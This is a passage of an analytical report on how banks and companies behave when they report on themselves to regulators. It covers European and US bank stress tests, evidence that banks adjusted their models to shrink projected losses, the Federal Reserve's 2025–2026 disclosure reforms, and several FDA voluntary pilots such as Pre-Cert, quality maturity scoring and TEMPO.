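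The ECB also scores banks' controls itself. Abidi and colleagues used the difference between a bank's own score and the ECB's, averaged over 2020 and 2021, to help predict spending. They did not report whether the difference narrowed after the cyber test, or whether it narrowed more at the 28 banks that had to prove they could restore their systems.

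## Bank stress tests in which banks calculate their own losses

Authorities publish the results of capital stress tests for each bank, so outsiders can compare a bank's own figures with what later happened or with what it projected two years earlier. They can't do this with the ECB's cyber test. But supervisors used the capital stress test results to decide how much capital each bank needed. The tests are therefore evidence of how banks behave when money depends on results they calculate themselves, but not of how the same banks would behave if nothing depended on those results.

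### Tests that investors believed and tests they did not

In early 2009, investors did not know which large American banks would survive. The Federal Reserve and other regulators gave the 19 largest banks two scenarios and had them estimate their losses for 2009 and 2010. More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts then reviewed the estimates, compared them across banks and adjusted those they found unconvincing.

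In its May 2009 results report, the Federal Reserve estimated that the banks would lose about $600 billion in the worse scenario. It named ten banks that had to raise a combined $75 billion, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America. The report also gave each bank's projected losses by type of loan, so an investor who expected mortgages to do worse could recalculate the bank's total.

Judge credits the rigor of this test to Congress's $700 billion backstop, which made it safer for supervisors to reveal bad results. Suppose a supervisor finds that a bank is $30 billion short and nobody has money to fill the gap. Announcing the shortfall could start a run on the bank, so the supervisor is tempted to accept the bank's own milder figure or choose a scenario in which the shortfall never appears. The announcement is much less dangerous if the Treasury is ready to supply the money. Investors can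 see this too, so they have more reason to believe a pass when the supervisor could have failed the bank with much less risk of a run. Nine of the ten banks eventually met their targets without new public money, and only GMAC, which mainly financed car purchases, went back to the Treasury.

No comparable fund backed the European tests of the next two years. In 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors reported that seven of 91 banks had failed the test, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The seven were Germany's Hypo Real Estate, Greece's ATEbank and five groups of Spanish savings banks. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland asked for international loans, largely because of the cost of rescuing its banks.

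The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced the committee, ran the 2011 test and failed eight of 90 banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender, had a capital ratio of 10.4% under the adverse scenario, more than twice the pass mark. Within three months, governments had to break it up and guarantee its debts.

| Test | Banks | Banks below the pass mark | Combined shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion |
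| EU, 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion |
| EU, 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion |
| EU, 2014 | 123 | 24 | €24.6 billion |
| EU, 2016 | 51 | No pass mark | None calculated |

These figures come from the authorities' own reports. The European shortfalls were small in large part because of how the tests treated government bonds. The 2010 test applied market losses only to bonds that banks held for trading, and banks held most of their bonds outside their trading accounts. Neither test assumed that a European government would default. In December 2011 the EBA counted the bonds at market prices, raised the required capital ratio to 9%, and found a shortfall of about €115 billion.

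Judge's argument fits this history well. Each European government had to rescue its own banks, and an accurate figure for losses on government bonds would have alarmed lenders to both the banks and the governments. But one American test and two European ones can't isolate the effect of the backstop. The American regulators also worked as one team, while European supervisors mostly checked banks from their own countries.

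In 2014 the ECB examined the quality of banks' loans before the stress test, and many more banks failed it. Italy's Monte dei Paschi di Siena had the largest shortfall. In the 2016 test, the adverse scenario wiped out its capital, and the Italian government rescued it in 2017. So a test in which banks use their own models can still show that a bank is in serious trouble.

### Recovering a bank's model from its results

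In the EBA's tests, each bank projects its losses by applying the published scenarios to the loans it held on a fixed date, assuming that its balance sheet stays the same. Supervisors compare the projections with those of their own "challenger" model and question the bank about differences. Once the two sides agree, the EBA publishes the results in great detail.

The bank's model stays secret, but outsiders can see what went into it and what came out. Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara used this in *Backtesting European Stress Tests* (2017) to estimate the model each bank had in effect applied. A bank reports separate loss rates for each country and type of loan, and the scenario is different in each country, so a single test provides many observations. The researchers can then fit an equation of this kind:

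projected loss rate = a part specific to the bank + the effect of growth, inflation and unemployment

To project the bank's total losses, researchers multiply the loss rates by its loans and add up the results. The equation is useful because they can put any scenario into it.

Philippon and colleagues entered what actually happened to the economy after the 2011 and 2014 tests into the equation, then compared the losses it predicted with the losses banks later reported. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) summarizes their conclusion as "informative and not biased". Philippon and colleagues found some evidence, however, that banks underestimated their exposure in countries whose banking systems had been weaker to begin with.

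This can be reconciled with Dexia's troubles, and with the criticism that the weakest banks did best in the 2011 test, because the method examines only losses on loans. Dexia got into trouble because it held a lot of government debt and relied on short-term borrowing that dried up. A bank can forecast its loan losses accurately, pass the test and fail soon afterward from a cause the test left out.

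### Smaller losses from new models

In *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), Federal Reserve economists Niepmann and Stebunovs used the same method to compare each bank's 2016 projections with what it would have projected that year if it had kept its 2014 model.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans. Its 2014 model uses a loss rate of 1%, plus half a percentage point for every percentage point that unemployment rises. In the 2014 scenario unemployment rises by two points, so the bank projects losses of €2 billion. In the 2016 scenario it rises by four points, which would give €3 billion with the old model, but the bank reports €2.2 billion. The harsher scenario added €1 billion to the projected losses, and changes in the model removed €0.8 billion.

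Niepmann and Stebunovs made this calculation for the banks in both tests, adding a term for changes in the banks' lending. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks where the new scenario would have caused the largest losses. For many of these banks, the new model brought projected losses back toward the 2014 figure, as in the example. The reductions also tended to be larger in larger portfolios, where a change has the most effect on the bank's total losses.

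With the 2014 models, the banks' combined loan losses would have been about 28% higher than they reported. The effect varied widely between banks, and at the ten that gained most, the model changes reduced losses by the equivalent of 15% of the bank's core capital. For a bank whose capital is 12% of its risk-weighted assets, that is nearly two percentage points before tax, which could easily decide the result of a test with a pass mark.

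The 2016 test had no pass mark, but supervisors still used it to set each bank's capital for the following year. In the two days after the results came out, share prices and the cost of insuring debt against default both rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced their projected losses more. If investors had thought that these banks' loans had become safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors expected supervisors to require less capital, which would allow larger payouts to shareholders but leave lenders with less protection.

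The method takes the scenario as given, so it would miss leniency by the authorities. At the time, Money and Banking's *Are European stress tests stressful enough* pointed out that the EBA's 2016 scenario tended to assume stronger growth in Britain and the United States than those countries' authorities did in their own tests.

### Could better modeling explain the pattern?

Niepmann and Stebunovs give three reasons to doubt that banks were improving their models because two years of new data had shown the 2014 versions to be too pessimistic. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for changes in the riskiness of the banks' loans, as measured by regulators' formulas. The banks that changed their models most had the least to fix, because their 2014 models had best predicted actual losses from 2013 to 2016. On average, the 2016 models predicted losses no better than the 2014 ones.

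The second reply is the most persuasive, though nothing in those years was as severe as the adverse scenario. A model can predict ordinary losses well and still overestimate losses in a deep recession. In this study, a bank that corrected such a fault would look like one that was gaming the test.

Banks may also have learned from each other. In 2014, supervisors had shown banks how their figures compared with their peers'. A bank whose model reacted unusually strongly to a recession would have projected the largest increase in losses under a harsher scenario and had the best reason to move toward the average. This would produce the same pattern without any attempt to mislead. But banks with unusually mild models should then have raised their projections, and the total would not have fallen by so much.

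The ECB economist Christoffer Kok had access to data that Niepmann and Stebunovs lacked. His *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away* shows the same pattern among euro-area banks. For every 10% that the new scenario would have added to losses, changes in the models took off roughly 6%. But the average change in the models was small compared with the differences between banks, so many banks' models must have become harsher, which gives some support to the idea that banks were converging.

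Published results already include supervisors' corrections, so Kok also examined the banks' initial submissions. If banks were biasing their figures in their own favor, the pattern should be stronger there. It was much stronger in two of the four versions of the analysis, with model changes offsetting all of the scenario's effect or more. In the other two it was weaker and not statistically significant. Kok interpreted these results as support for the original finding, which seems a little generous given how mixed they were.

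His last check weakened the result more than the earlier ones had. To project smaller losses in a recession, a bank has to make its model less sensitive to the economy, so Kok counted only changes of that kind. With the economic variables that Niepmann and Stebunovs had used, the pattern was weaker but still there. When he used others, such as property prices or bond yields, it disappeared in all five versions and reversed in two of them. All six versions fitted the banks' projections about equally well, so there is little reason to prefer the one that suggests banks changed their models to reduce their projected losses.

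Estimation error could also produce the pattern the study reports. The scenario's effect and the model's effect are both calculated from the same estimate of what the old model would have projected under the new scenario, so an error in that estimate pushes them in opposite directions at every bank. In the example, the estimate is €3 billion, which makes the scenario's effect +€1 billion and the model's effect −€0.8 billion. If the true figure was €2.2 billion, the bank never changed its model, yet it would still appear to have faced a large increase in losses and modeled most of it away.

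The market reaction is useful because random errors in the researchers' equation should not predict share prices. It isn't evidence of what the banks intended, since investors would expect lower capital requirements after a good result however the bank had achieved it. Kok was sympathetic to the idea of strategic behavior but doubted that the version of the paper he discussed could support strong conclusions. The bibliographic record for Niepmann and Stebunovs lists a later version, published in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2024.

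Some banks probably chose models to make their losses look smaller. They had a motive, and other research has found banks doing similar things. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a German study, in which banks that switched to their own risk models for calculating capital projected lower losses, and a US study, in which banks short of capital underestimated their risks. How much of the 28% came from such choices is much less certain. Philippon and colleagues' result does not contradict the claim that banks chose models this way, because they studied the 2011 and 2014 models, and the alleged behavior came afterward.

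### What close questioning changed

In 2016, the banks that relied most on their own risk models had the most room for adjustment, because those models are complex enough to hide choices that suit the bank. Supervisors' attention seems to have mattered too. Between 2014 and 2016, models tended to become more accurate at banks with little capital to spare and less accurate at well-capitalized banks. Niepmann and Stebunovs suspect that supervisors had concentrated on the banks with little spare capital and left the others alone.

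Kok later studied this attention directly with Müller and two other colleagues in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (2023). They used confidential records of the exchanges between banks and supervisors during the 2016 test. When a bank's first submission looked wrong, supervisors flagged it, and the bank had to correct or justify the figure. The records include the number of flags, the length of the exchanges and the amount of capital at stake.

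After the test, banks that took part reduced their credit risk compared with banks that didn't, and those that had faced more intrusive questioning reduced it more. Kok, Müller and colleagues found no similar effect from higher capital requirements or from publicity, which makes this result the closest parallel to the scrutiny channel in the cyber test. They also found that questioning reduced risk only at banks with a strong risk-management culture. The climate exercises also had the most effect on banks that were already committed.

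The early results Kok presented in his discussion were somewhat mixed. He compared the tested banks with two other groups through the end of 2017. Relative to banks that had never taken the test, new defaults and four other measures of risk fell, but the share of a loan that banks expected to lose after a default rose. Relative to banks that had taken the 2014 test but not the 2016 one, only the measures of defaults clearly improved.

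Banks with bad loans and poor data get more questions, or flags, from supervisors, who are also pressing those banks hardest to clean up for other reasons. In March 2017, midway through the period Kok, Müller and colleagues examined, the ECB told the banks it supervises how it expected them to reduce their bad loans. Since the 2016 results also fed into capital, a bank had two reasons to take a flag seriously. Kok and colleagues tried to separate these reasons statistically.

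Shading and discipline may both have happened. A bank may submit a flattering figure, argue about it for weeks and come away with a better idea of which loans worry its supervisor. In a pilot, the questions an authority asks after the first submission may be more useful than the submission itself. The authority should also keep both the first and the corrected figures. Kok could look for shading before correction only because the ECB had kept the banks' first figures.

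### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

Niepmann and Stebunovs suggested that Europe could prevent shading by copying the United States, where the Federal Reserve calculates losses itself and applies the same model to every bank. American banks therefore can't adjust the model, but they could adjust their loans and investments to suit it if they knew how it worked. For years, the Federal Reserve did not disclose many of the model's details.

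That is now changing. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would revise its test, and the same month groups representing the large banks sued it for more openness and a say in the process. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) published its models, proposed changes to them and asked for comments on the scenarios it planned to use in 2026. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) settled on scenarios much like those it had proposed. It also froze until 2027 the capital buffers that depend on the test, when it could calculate them with models that took the comments into account.

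The 2026 test therefore went ahead with no change in capital at stake. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since a reform in 2020. This is poor evidence about how banks behave when the consequences disappear, because the Federal Reserve did the calculations, the freeze was temporary, and Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, had already described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards.

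The board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models, and will base each bank's buffer on the average of that bank's last two results. According to a Chinese news report on the vote (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*), the averaging begins in 2028, and the Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

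Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the proposal as a matter of due process. She argued that the Fed should not set capital requirements in a way that is "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". Banking groups add that they can plan better if they know how the test works. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in the models, which matters because every bank's result depends on the same equations.

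Barr cast the only vote against the proposals. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, as the theory of model secrecy suggests. They could also hedge their positions just for the date of the test. If they all favor the same assets, a mistake in the model becomes a danger to the whole system. He also expects banks to put less work into their own risk models, since only the official one counts, and he points out that the Federal Reserve can't take back what it has published.

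Barr's less familiar argument is that banks' comments can make the model too lenient. Suppose the model makes ten errors of equal size, five that exaggerate losses and five that understate them, so it is about right overall. Banks will point out the errors that exaggerate losses and not the others. If the Federal Reserve fixes every error it hears about, each correction is justified but the model ends up too lenient. Barr calls this a one-way ratchet. Academics and campaign groups can comment too, but they have less data and much less money at stake.

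Barr thinks the Federal Reserve had begun to soften its models before any comments arrived. Changes to three of them would have raised the banks' projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion, or one percentage point of their risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve replied that a fourth change, to the model of banks' income before loan losses, would largely cancel this out. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new model relies on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. If he is right, the reform brings back a little of the self-reporting that caused trouble in the European test. In September the Federal Reserve asked for further comments on how it models part of this income.

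Supporters of the reform accept that banks might try to exploit the models. According to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, supervisors respond that examiners can watch for changes in a bank's portfolio and make sure it holds enough capital for them. That could work, but it relies more on examiners' judgment, which is harder for the public to inspect than a model. In a memo, Federal Reserve staff (2025) also proposed dropping a requirement for supporting documents that averaged more than 10,000 pages per bank. Many of those pages may have been useless, but without them examiners would have less of the banks' own work to consult when checking whether banks are exploiting the models.

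So far Barr's case rests mostly on predictions. He complains that the proposal conceded that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate its effect on capital. Researchers will be able to test his predictions in a few years by checking whether banks have grown fastest in the assets for which the published models project the lowest losses.

Some critics want to separate the test from the capital rule. According to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, Barr favors making the tests non-binding, raising the minimum capital requirement for all large banks, and leaving risks specific to one bank to supervisors' discretion. 鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, likewise wants supervisors to use the test to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and push for corrections. The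 Federal Reserve could then change the scenario every year and keep its models private without denying banks due process, because no bank's capital requirement would follow automatically from the result.

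## The FDA's voluntary pilots

The FDA's pilots were voluntary, unlike the supervisory stress tests that banks must take, so a company could avoid an awkward question by staying out. The agency has run several such programs since 2017, and its records show what companies were willing to supply and what they got in return. Most of this evidence comes from the FDA itself, which designed the programs and had its own reasons to want them to succeed.

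### Appraising the developer

In 1976 Congress sorted medical devices into three classes, with stricter requirements for riskier devices. The FDA came to think this system suited software badly. A developer can improve a program or fix a fault quickly, but the requirements for each class are hard to change. In July 2017 the agency launched its Software Precertification pilot, known as Pre-Cert, to explore an alternative.

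Precertification was meant to let the FDA examine a developer closely once, and then each of its products less closely. If a company uses the same automated system to test an app that tracks blood sugar and another that detects irregular heartbeats, it has to describe that system twice under ordinary review. Under precertification, the FDA would assess the system once and could then focus its review of each app on whether that app works.

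Lenz (2022), in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, describes the four parts of the proposed program:

- An "excellence appraisal" would examine the company's practices and culture.
- The FDA would decide whether a particular product needed review before it went on sale.
- If so, that review would be shorter than usual.
- After the launch, data from real use would show whether the product was still safe and effective.

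The appraisal covered 12 topics, including leadership, risk management, testing and the supervision of outside contractors. It was based on the premise that a company that consistently follows good development practices will produce safe and effective software. This is plausible, but the FDA could confirm it only by comparing the products of companies that did well in the appraisal with those of companies that did badly.

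The nine participants still had to put every product through ordinary review. By taking part, they could help shape a faster route to market that they might later use. This gave them a good reason to help the FDA, but also a reason to make company appraisal look workable.

### Mock packages and ordinary reviews

The FDA planned two tests of its idea. In the first, staff re-examined applications the agency had already reviewed and asked whether a summary of a company's appraisal could have replaced some of the software documents. In the second, volunteers would send new products through ordinary review, and the FDA would compare the outcome with a mock package containing the appraisal and the shorter review. The mock package did not affect whether the product could go on sale.

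Judging the same product by both methods is a sound design because differences between products can't explain a difference in outcome. It also protected patients in case the new method was too lenient. But the FDA had few products to compare, and it concluded that this design had not been the best way to test the program. Its final report doesn't include the number of mock packages or how often the two methods led to the same decision.

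Nine companies would probably have been too few anyway to show whether the shorter review was safe. If each had supplied one product, and the review missed a serious fault in 10% of products, there would still have been about a 39% chance (0.9^9) that none of the nine had a missed fault.

The review of old applications was more informative. FDA reviewers could work with either a brief statement that a company had passed its appraisal, provided they were not expected to re-examine it, or a detailed report that they could study in depth. High-level summaries were the least useful and raised more questions than they answered, particularly for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal.

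This is likely because a reviewer can rely on her colleagues' judgment when she gets a brief statement and form her own when she gets a full report, while a summary gives her enough information to have doubts but not enough to resolve them. Both workable formats have drawbacks, however. Reviewers can rely on a brief statement only if the appraisal is trustworthy, which the pilot had yet to establish. Lenz points out that writing a detailed report for each device could take as much work as preparing the documents it was meant to replace.

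### Why the pilot taught less than hoped

The limit of nine came from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. The FDA could have requested that approval, so the law made a larger pilot harder but not impossible.

The FDA reduced the number of products further by confining the new approach to "De Novo" applications, which are for new kinds of device, so it couldn't try the approach on a broad sample. When the agency grants a De Novo application, it also sets conditions for every later device that is substantially equivalent. Any conditions written for a Pre-Cert participant would therefore have bound competitors that never joined.

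The FDA couldn't demand more than existing law required, so it had no power to find out whether a company had left something out because the data didn't exist, were expensive to collect or looked bad.

The FDA also chose not to set criteria or performance indicators before the first appraisals, which limited what it could learn. It didn't want to constrain the design too early and hoped the appraisals would help it choose the criteria and indicators. The results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions.

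Starting without criteria is reasonable when an agency doesn't yet know what to measure, but it lets each company choose what to show. If one company shows its excellent automated testing and another its excellent handling of complaints, the agency learns that each has a strength, but not which is better at either task or whether the first answers its complaints at all. A second round with fixed questions would have helped, especially at companies that had not influenced the choice of questions.

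The FDA similarly concluded that any routine appraisal program would need to define in advance what it assesses, and would need trained teams that produce standardized results. Companies could then collect the right data before an appraisal, but they could also focus on the practices being assessed and neglect the rest, as banks may have done with the ECB's published list of climate disclosures.

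### 250 indicators in nine categories

The FDA struggled to combine companies' data because the companies measured much the same things in different ways. The agency collected more than 250 overlapping indicators from site visits, appraisals, a workshop, public comments and published research. It sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, use by customers, regression testing, releases, rollbacks, services and security. Regression testing checks that a change to one part of a program hasn't broken another. A rollback returns users to an earlier version after an update goes wrong.

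The formulas look precise, but many are easy to misread or improve artificially.

| Indicator | How companies calculated it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Defect density | Confirmed defects per thousand lines of code | A company that looks less hard for defects scores better |
| Critical defect rate | Critical defects divided by all reported defects | Recording more trivial defects lowers the rate |
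| Deployment failure rate | Number of failed updates in 30 days | A company that updates often has more chances to fail |
| User training completeness rate | Share of help calls caused by poor training | A high figure is bad, although the name suggests otherwise |

A company with 5 critical defects among 50 has a critical defect rate of 10%. If it starts recording 50 more cosmetic faults, the rate falls to 5%, although the software is no safer. The company may not have meant to mislead anyone, since recording small faults is good practice. To compare companies, an agency therefore has to define what counts as a defect and how hard a company must look for one.

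The FDA's published examples also generally lack target values and acceptable ranges. A reader can use them to calculate a company's complaint rate but can't tell whether the result is good. An agency could choose measures from the list, but it would still have to decide what results are acceptable before using them to assess companies. Lenz suggests that many of the practices in the report were already good ways of complying with existing quality rules.

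The FDA learned more from tracking indicators than from reading companies' procedures alone. For example, a procedure may require staff to investigate every serious complaint within a week, but the complaint log records whether they did. The agency also distinguished companies by maturity. Some could show that they followed their documented processes, some could show that they used indicators to support the safety of their products, and the most mature could point to a specific improvement they had made because of an indicator.

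Such an occasion is fairly strong evidence that a company measures for its own benefit and not just to impress inspectors. The data often came from event logs that companies already kept, so they are less likely to have produced the figures for the FDA. The agency's inspectors got more depth from in-person visits, but they also found remote meetings and data reviews valuable. The value of remote reviews matters for cost, because an authority can review data remotely far more often than it can send a team.

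### Why products still needed their own review

The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace reviewing each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It considered these product reviews particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it wanted further work before deciding which could be sold based on a company appraisal alone.

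A company can have excellent testing, prompt repairs and cautious management, and still train its heartbeat detector on too few elderly patients. Its general practices make this mistake less likely, but only evidence about the detector can show whether the company made it. Appraising the company could still save work by covering the parts of a review that are the same for all its products, and the FDA thought a future system might use it this way.

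The FDA closed its Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022, concluding that the full approach was impractical under existing law and that a new system would require legislation. The agency's web page *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* still stated this conclusion in July 2026.

The pilot's shortcomings did not surprise Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who mostly represents established device companies and had warned the FDA for years that it lacked the necessary powers. Interviewed in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022), he argued that the agency had wasted time on a plan it should have known was unworkable. He also suspected that it wanted company data partly to "embarrass" firms into changing. If volunteers had shared that suspicion, they would have had a reason to withhold data, even though the pilot carried no penalties.

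Appraisal may also favor established companies, which have years of data to show. A start-up with a better product might have no complaint history. Pre-Cert could not show how serious this problem was, because it had too few companies and no agreed scores for comparing them.

### The Clinical Data Summary pilot

In January 2018 the FDA launched its next experiment, the Clinical Data Summary pilot, which asked companies to publish parts of trial reports that the agency already had. When the FDA approves a new drug, it releases its own reviewers' assessments, which can run to hundreds of pages. The pilot tested whether excerpts from the company's reports would help people understand the decision.

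The FDA's guidance for industry (2018) said the agency would post the main body of the report for each pivotal trial, meaning a trial that established the drug's safety and effectiveness, along with the trial's protocol, any amendments, and the statistical analysis plan. It would not post full listings of patient data or detailed accounts of individual patients' adverse events. The protocol and analysis plan are especially useful because they state what the company intended to measure, so a reader can compare them with the results and see whether the company changed its main measure.

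The agency approached the sponsors of fewer than ten drug applications, chosen for their novelty and clinical importance. One agreed and the rest declined, according to an FDA notice (2019). The volunteer was Janssen, with its prostate cancer drug Erleada (FDAnews, *FDA Trials Pilot Attracts One Volunteer*, 2019).

These refusals were only about public disclosure, which makes them informative in a way that Pre-Cert was not. The companies had already run the trials and given the reports to the FDA, so taking part would not have required them to measure anything more or tell the regulator anything new. They would have had to remove confidential material from long documents and let competitors and critics study the rest. In return, the pilot offered no faster review, relief from any rule or payment.

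By the unravelling argument, Janssen's agreement should have made the other companies look bad. But the FDA's notice did not name them, so doctors and investors couldn't tell a company that had refused from one that the agency had never asked. Publishing the list of invited companies would have put more pressure on them to join, but it would have made the pilot less voluntary.

The pilot ended on March 26, 2020. Brennan (2020), in *FDA Ends CSR Pilot, Plots New Approach for Disclosing Study Reports*, wrote that weak participation had led the agency to back away from it the previous year. The FDA did not mention in its closing statement that only one company had joined. It instead blamed the cost of preparing nearly identical documents under different countries' disclosure rules, and suggested an international library where companies could choose to publish summaries and supply full reports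 on request.

The two explanations are compatible, since companies may have declined because of the burden of redaction. But someone who read only the closing statement could easily think the program had run as planned. Regulators can also choose which results to emphasize.

The FDA had meanwhile developed an "integrated review", a more readable document written by its own staff, and was considering whether to focus on that. BIO, a biotechnology trade group, preferred this option because it believed trial reports would add no significant insight into how the agency judged a drug's benefits and risks. It also argued that sponsors already published protocols and analysis plans after their trials ended. Public Citizen, a consumer group, strongly objected to the new document because it would replace the more detailed reviews that the FDA had posted for years.

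### Scoring drug factories

The FDA had more success getting drug manufacturers to let outsiders assess their factories. It wanted to reduce drug shortages. According to *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026), 42% of shortages between 2022 and 2024 began with quality problems or manufacturing delays. Buyers can't easily see which factories are reliable, so a manufacturer that invests in better quality control may get no reward for it.

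The agency's quality metrics program focused on standard manufacturing figures, such as the share of batches a factory accepts for sale. These figures have the same weakness as the software indicators, because a factory can raise that share by improving production or by relaxing inspections. The agency then shifted the program's emphasis toward "quality management maturity", a broader judgment of how well a factory is run, as Citeline's *US FDA Launches Quality Maturity Pilots That Reward High-Performing OTC, Rx Manufacturers* reported.

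Seven American makers of finished drugs and eight foreign makers of active ingredients joined the first two maturity pilots, which ended in September 2021 and March 2022. The FDA offered regulatory flexibility to companies with high scores, and Citeline noted that companies could also gain a competitive advantage by publishing their ratings. The assessments were separate from inspections, and the agency did not use them to judge whether a factory complied with manufacturing rules. Participants estimated that an assessment took them about 100 hours.

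Outside contractors scored the factories. The American factories first rated themselves on 24 questions, and the assessors then questioned them and gave their own ratings. *CDER's Quality Management Maturity Pilots* (Maguire, 2022) shows an extract from one factory's report, with nine items scored from 1 to 5. The factory and the assessors gave the same score on six items, and the factory scored itself lower on the other three. The factory's average was 3.0, and the assessors' was 3.3.

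This is a rare published comparison of a volunteer's self-assessment with an outside assessment, and it makes the factory look candid or even too modest. But the FDA chose the example, and one factory's scores are little evidence about the other six. The two sets of scores were also not independent, because the assessors considered the factory's self-assessment when deciding their own ratings.

Maguire's lessons from these pilots resemble those from Pre-Cert. The assessors needed objective criteria for distinguishing one level from the next, documents to back up what factories told them, and a consistent way of settling disagreements among themselves. In 2024 the FDA tried again with nine factories, using a standard set of questions and descriptions of each level. For example, a factory scored 2 on the use of risk management in decisions if it considered risk inconsistently, and 4 if it considered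 it systematically at every stage of a product's life.

Teams of three assessors spent five days on each factory and gave full credit only for answers the factory could support with evidence. Twum published the scores with letters in place of the factories' names. The averages below come from those scores.

| Practice area | Average score | Lowest factory | Highest factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to quality | 3.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
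| Business continuity | 3.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Advanced quality system | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Technical excellence | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Employee engagement | 4.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

The factories differed much more than the practice areas did. Across all five areas, the best factory averaged 4.6 and the worst 2.4. Two factories averaged below 3, even though only companies with a clean FDA inspection record could take part, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *QMM*. Either a clean record is compatible with rather immature management, or the new scale measures something that inspections don't.

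The low scores are also a mildly encouraging sign of candor. Two weak factories volunteered and let outsiders examine them for a week. They risked little, since the public couldn't identify them and the scores carried no penalty, and they may have expected to do better. A program that published names would probably have attracted fewer factories like these.

After the assessment, each factory chose at least one improvement, set measurable goals and met the assessors twice to discuss progress. Twum reports that the scoring distinguished between factories and that the factories used the feedback to make plans. He doesn't report whether they carried out those plans, or whether factories with higher scores had fewer shortages, the result that matters most to patients. The FDA ran a second round from September 2025 to April 2026 and invited applications for a third in February 2026. With enough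 rounds, it could check the scores against later shortages.

### Relief from enforcement in return for data

Some programs offer companies a more tangible reward. In the FDA's Voluntary Improvement Program for device manufacturers, outside appraisers assess how well a site works, and in return the agency may inspect the site less often and review some manufacturing changes faster. The TEMPO pilot for digital health devices goes further and can let a company offer a product for a use the FDA has not yet authorized.

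The FDA announced its TEMPO pilot on December 5, 2025, according to the law firm Akin. The pilot is open to American manufacturers of devices for common chronic conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain and depression, as long as the device poses no potential for serious risk. Manufacturers can ask the FDA for "enforcement discretion", which means the agency chooses not to enforce certain requirements. Some governments now offer comparable waivers to companies that use AI.

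According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the regulatory relief can cover requirements for authorization before sale, experimental devices, informed consent, and ethics boards. It applies only when the device is used for care under ACCESS, a new Medicare model that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions. A participant can therefore reach paying customers before it finishes proving that its product works.

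In return, participants must collect, monitor and report data on how their devices perform in real use. The FDA also expects them to apply for ordinary authorization eventually, using those data. When it considers a manufacturer, it may ask for:

- evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help patients
- a plan for reducing risks and for collecting and reporting data
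- performance goals and a statistical analysis plan
- a timeline for collecting the data and applying for authorization
- a plan for interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress.

The FDA describes this information as potentially helpful, not as a fixed list of duties, and the details can vary by device. In a presentation on the pilot, the agency added that the relief may also depend on cautions in a device's labeling and on keeping certain records.

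Setting goals and an analysis plan at the start would avoid Pre-Cert's main design flaw. A company that promises to report average blood sugar after six months can't quietly switch to reporting customer satisfaction if the blood sugar results disappoint. But the company proposes its own goals, so the FDA has to object if they are too easy. The list also doesn't mention a comparison group. Patients who sign up when their condition is unusually bad may improve on their own, as the laggard banks in the cyber test may have done, making an ineffective device look useful.

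TEMPO's rewards may also discourage participants from reporting problems. Reporting a serious problem helps the FDA protect patients, but a participant may fear losing the exemption that lets it offer the device. It will also use its data to support a later application for authorization. TEMPO therefore has larger consequences for participants than Pre-Cert did, and outside checks of the data would be more useful.

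The FDA began taking applications on January 2, 2026. It announced the first participant, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, on July 22 (FDA, 2026). Dexcom's Glucose Health Program is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and may help people with prediabetes control their blood sugar. The FDA plans to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026, so it is too early to say whether the exchange produces reliable data.

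### Who volunteers, and who evaluates

Rewards alone don't explain how many companies joined.

| Program | Reward or relief | Companies or sites taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Cert, 2017–2022 | Influence over a possible faster route to market | 9 |
| Clinical Data Summary, 2018–2020 | None | 1 |
| First quality maturity pilots, 2020–2022 | Possible regulatory flexibility, private feedback | 15 |
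| Quality maturity, 2024 round | Private feedback | 9 |
| TEMPO, from 2026 | Use of a device before authorization | 1 by July 2026 |

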